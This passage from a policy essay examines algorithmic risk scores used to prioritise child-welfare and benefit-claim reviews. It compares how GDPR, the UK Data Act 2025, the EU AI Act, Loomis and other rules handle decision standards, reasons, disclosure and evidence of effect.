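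In Northampton County, more of the highest-risk children entered foster care when supervisors had a score to help them choose cases for closer scrutiny. A tool for setting priorities can therefore affect families as much as one that recommends a decision, so its modest role is a poor reason to exempt it from review.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefits, is running a live test in 2026 of a model that chooses claims for review. The 2025 Act is poorly suited to such models because the software may choose claims entirely by itself, but being chosen may not count as a decision with a significant effect. By the time a decision does have such an effect, a caseworker has usually read the file.

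If a model picks 10,000 claims for review and 7,000 turn out to be correct, those 7,000 claimants may have had to find bank statements and answer questions, and some may have waited for money. They have nothing to appeal because no decision went against them, and the caseworkers did their job properly by clearing them. If the model picks out disabled claimants or renters too often, the harm is spread over thousands of reviews that each cleared the claimant, and only the department can see the pattern.

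In the United States, the federal government is helping to pay for more such tools. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter that opposes them, quotes the notice for a $6 million programme at the Department of Health and Human Services. The programme offers up to ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 to state, territorial and tribal child-welfare agencies. The agencies could pilot models that help with decisions "during hotline intake", flag high-risk cases during investigations or forecast maltreatment. Applications closed on 13 July 2026, the department expected to make awards around 30 September, and further rounds are due in 2027 and 2028.

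A funder is well placed to ask for the proof that Green wants. Larimer's tool cost less than the smallest of these awards, so even that award might leave some money for an evaluation, although a statewide system would cost more. Ten agencies could also jointly run a trial that would be too large for one. Detecting an effect as large as Larimer's would take about 9,200 children, or 920 from each agency. At Larimer's enrolment rate, each agency would need less than four months to enrol them, plus time for follow-up. The agencies would have to randomise who saw the score and count the same kinds of harm. The result would be an average over ten different tools and offices, but still far better evidence than ten separate pilots that each reported satisfied staff.

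### What each rule requires

A person can challenge the use of a score most easily if the agency has said how much risk is enough, the official has recorded a reason, the person can see the score, and someone has checked that using it does any good. The table shows how far each rule meets these conditions.

| Rule | Stated decision standard | Recorded reason | Score disclosed to the person | Evidence of effect |
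|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, where the score counts as the decision | No | No, but the person can contest the result | On request, with an explanation of the logic | No, only sound statistical methods |
| GDPR, where an official decides | No | No | Usually on request, as personal data | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No | No | Usually on request; people must also be told of solely automated decisions | No |
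| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No | No, only logs of the system's operation | No, but people can ask what part the system played | No, only accuracy tests and, for public bodies, a prior assessment of risks to rights |
| *State v. Loomis* | No | Yes, reasons that stand without the score | The score, but not how the software weighs the answers | No |
| New York City's yearly disclosures | No | No | No | No |
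| Green's proposal | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, before use |

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Many countries require officials to give reasons when they refuse a benefit or take a child into care, whether or not they used a computer. Those duties generally apply at the end of a case, so they don't help a family who wants to know why the agency chose to investigate them. Rights of access to records also have exceptions, so an agency may withhold records about a suspected crime or a child at risk.

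A general data-protection law could require a county to set and publish the level of danger at which it should visit a family, though it would be unreasonable to expect the law to set that level itself. Kentucky's bail law came closer to such a requirement than any rule in the table, because it specified which risk levels should normally lead to release without money bail. A defendant with a low score who had to pay bail could at least point to a rule the judge had not followed, even if the judge's only explanation was "flight risk".
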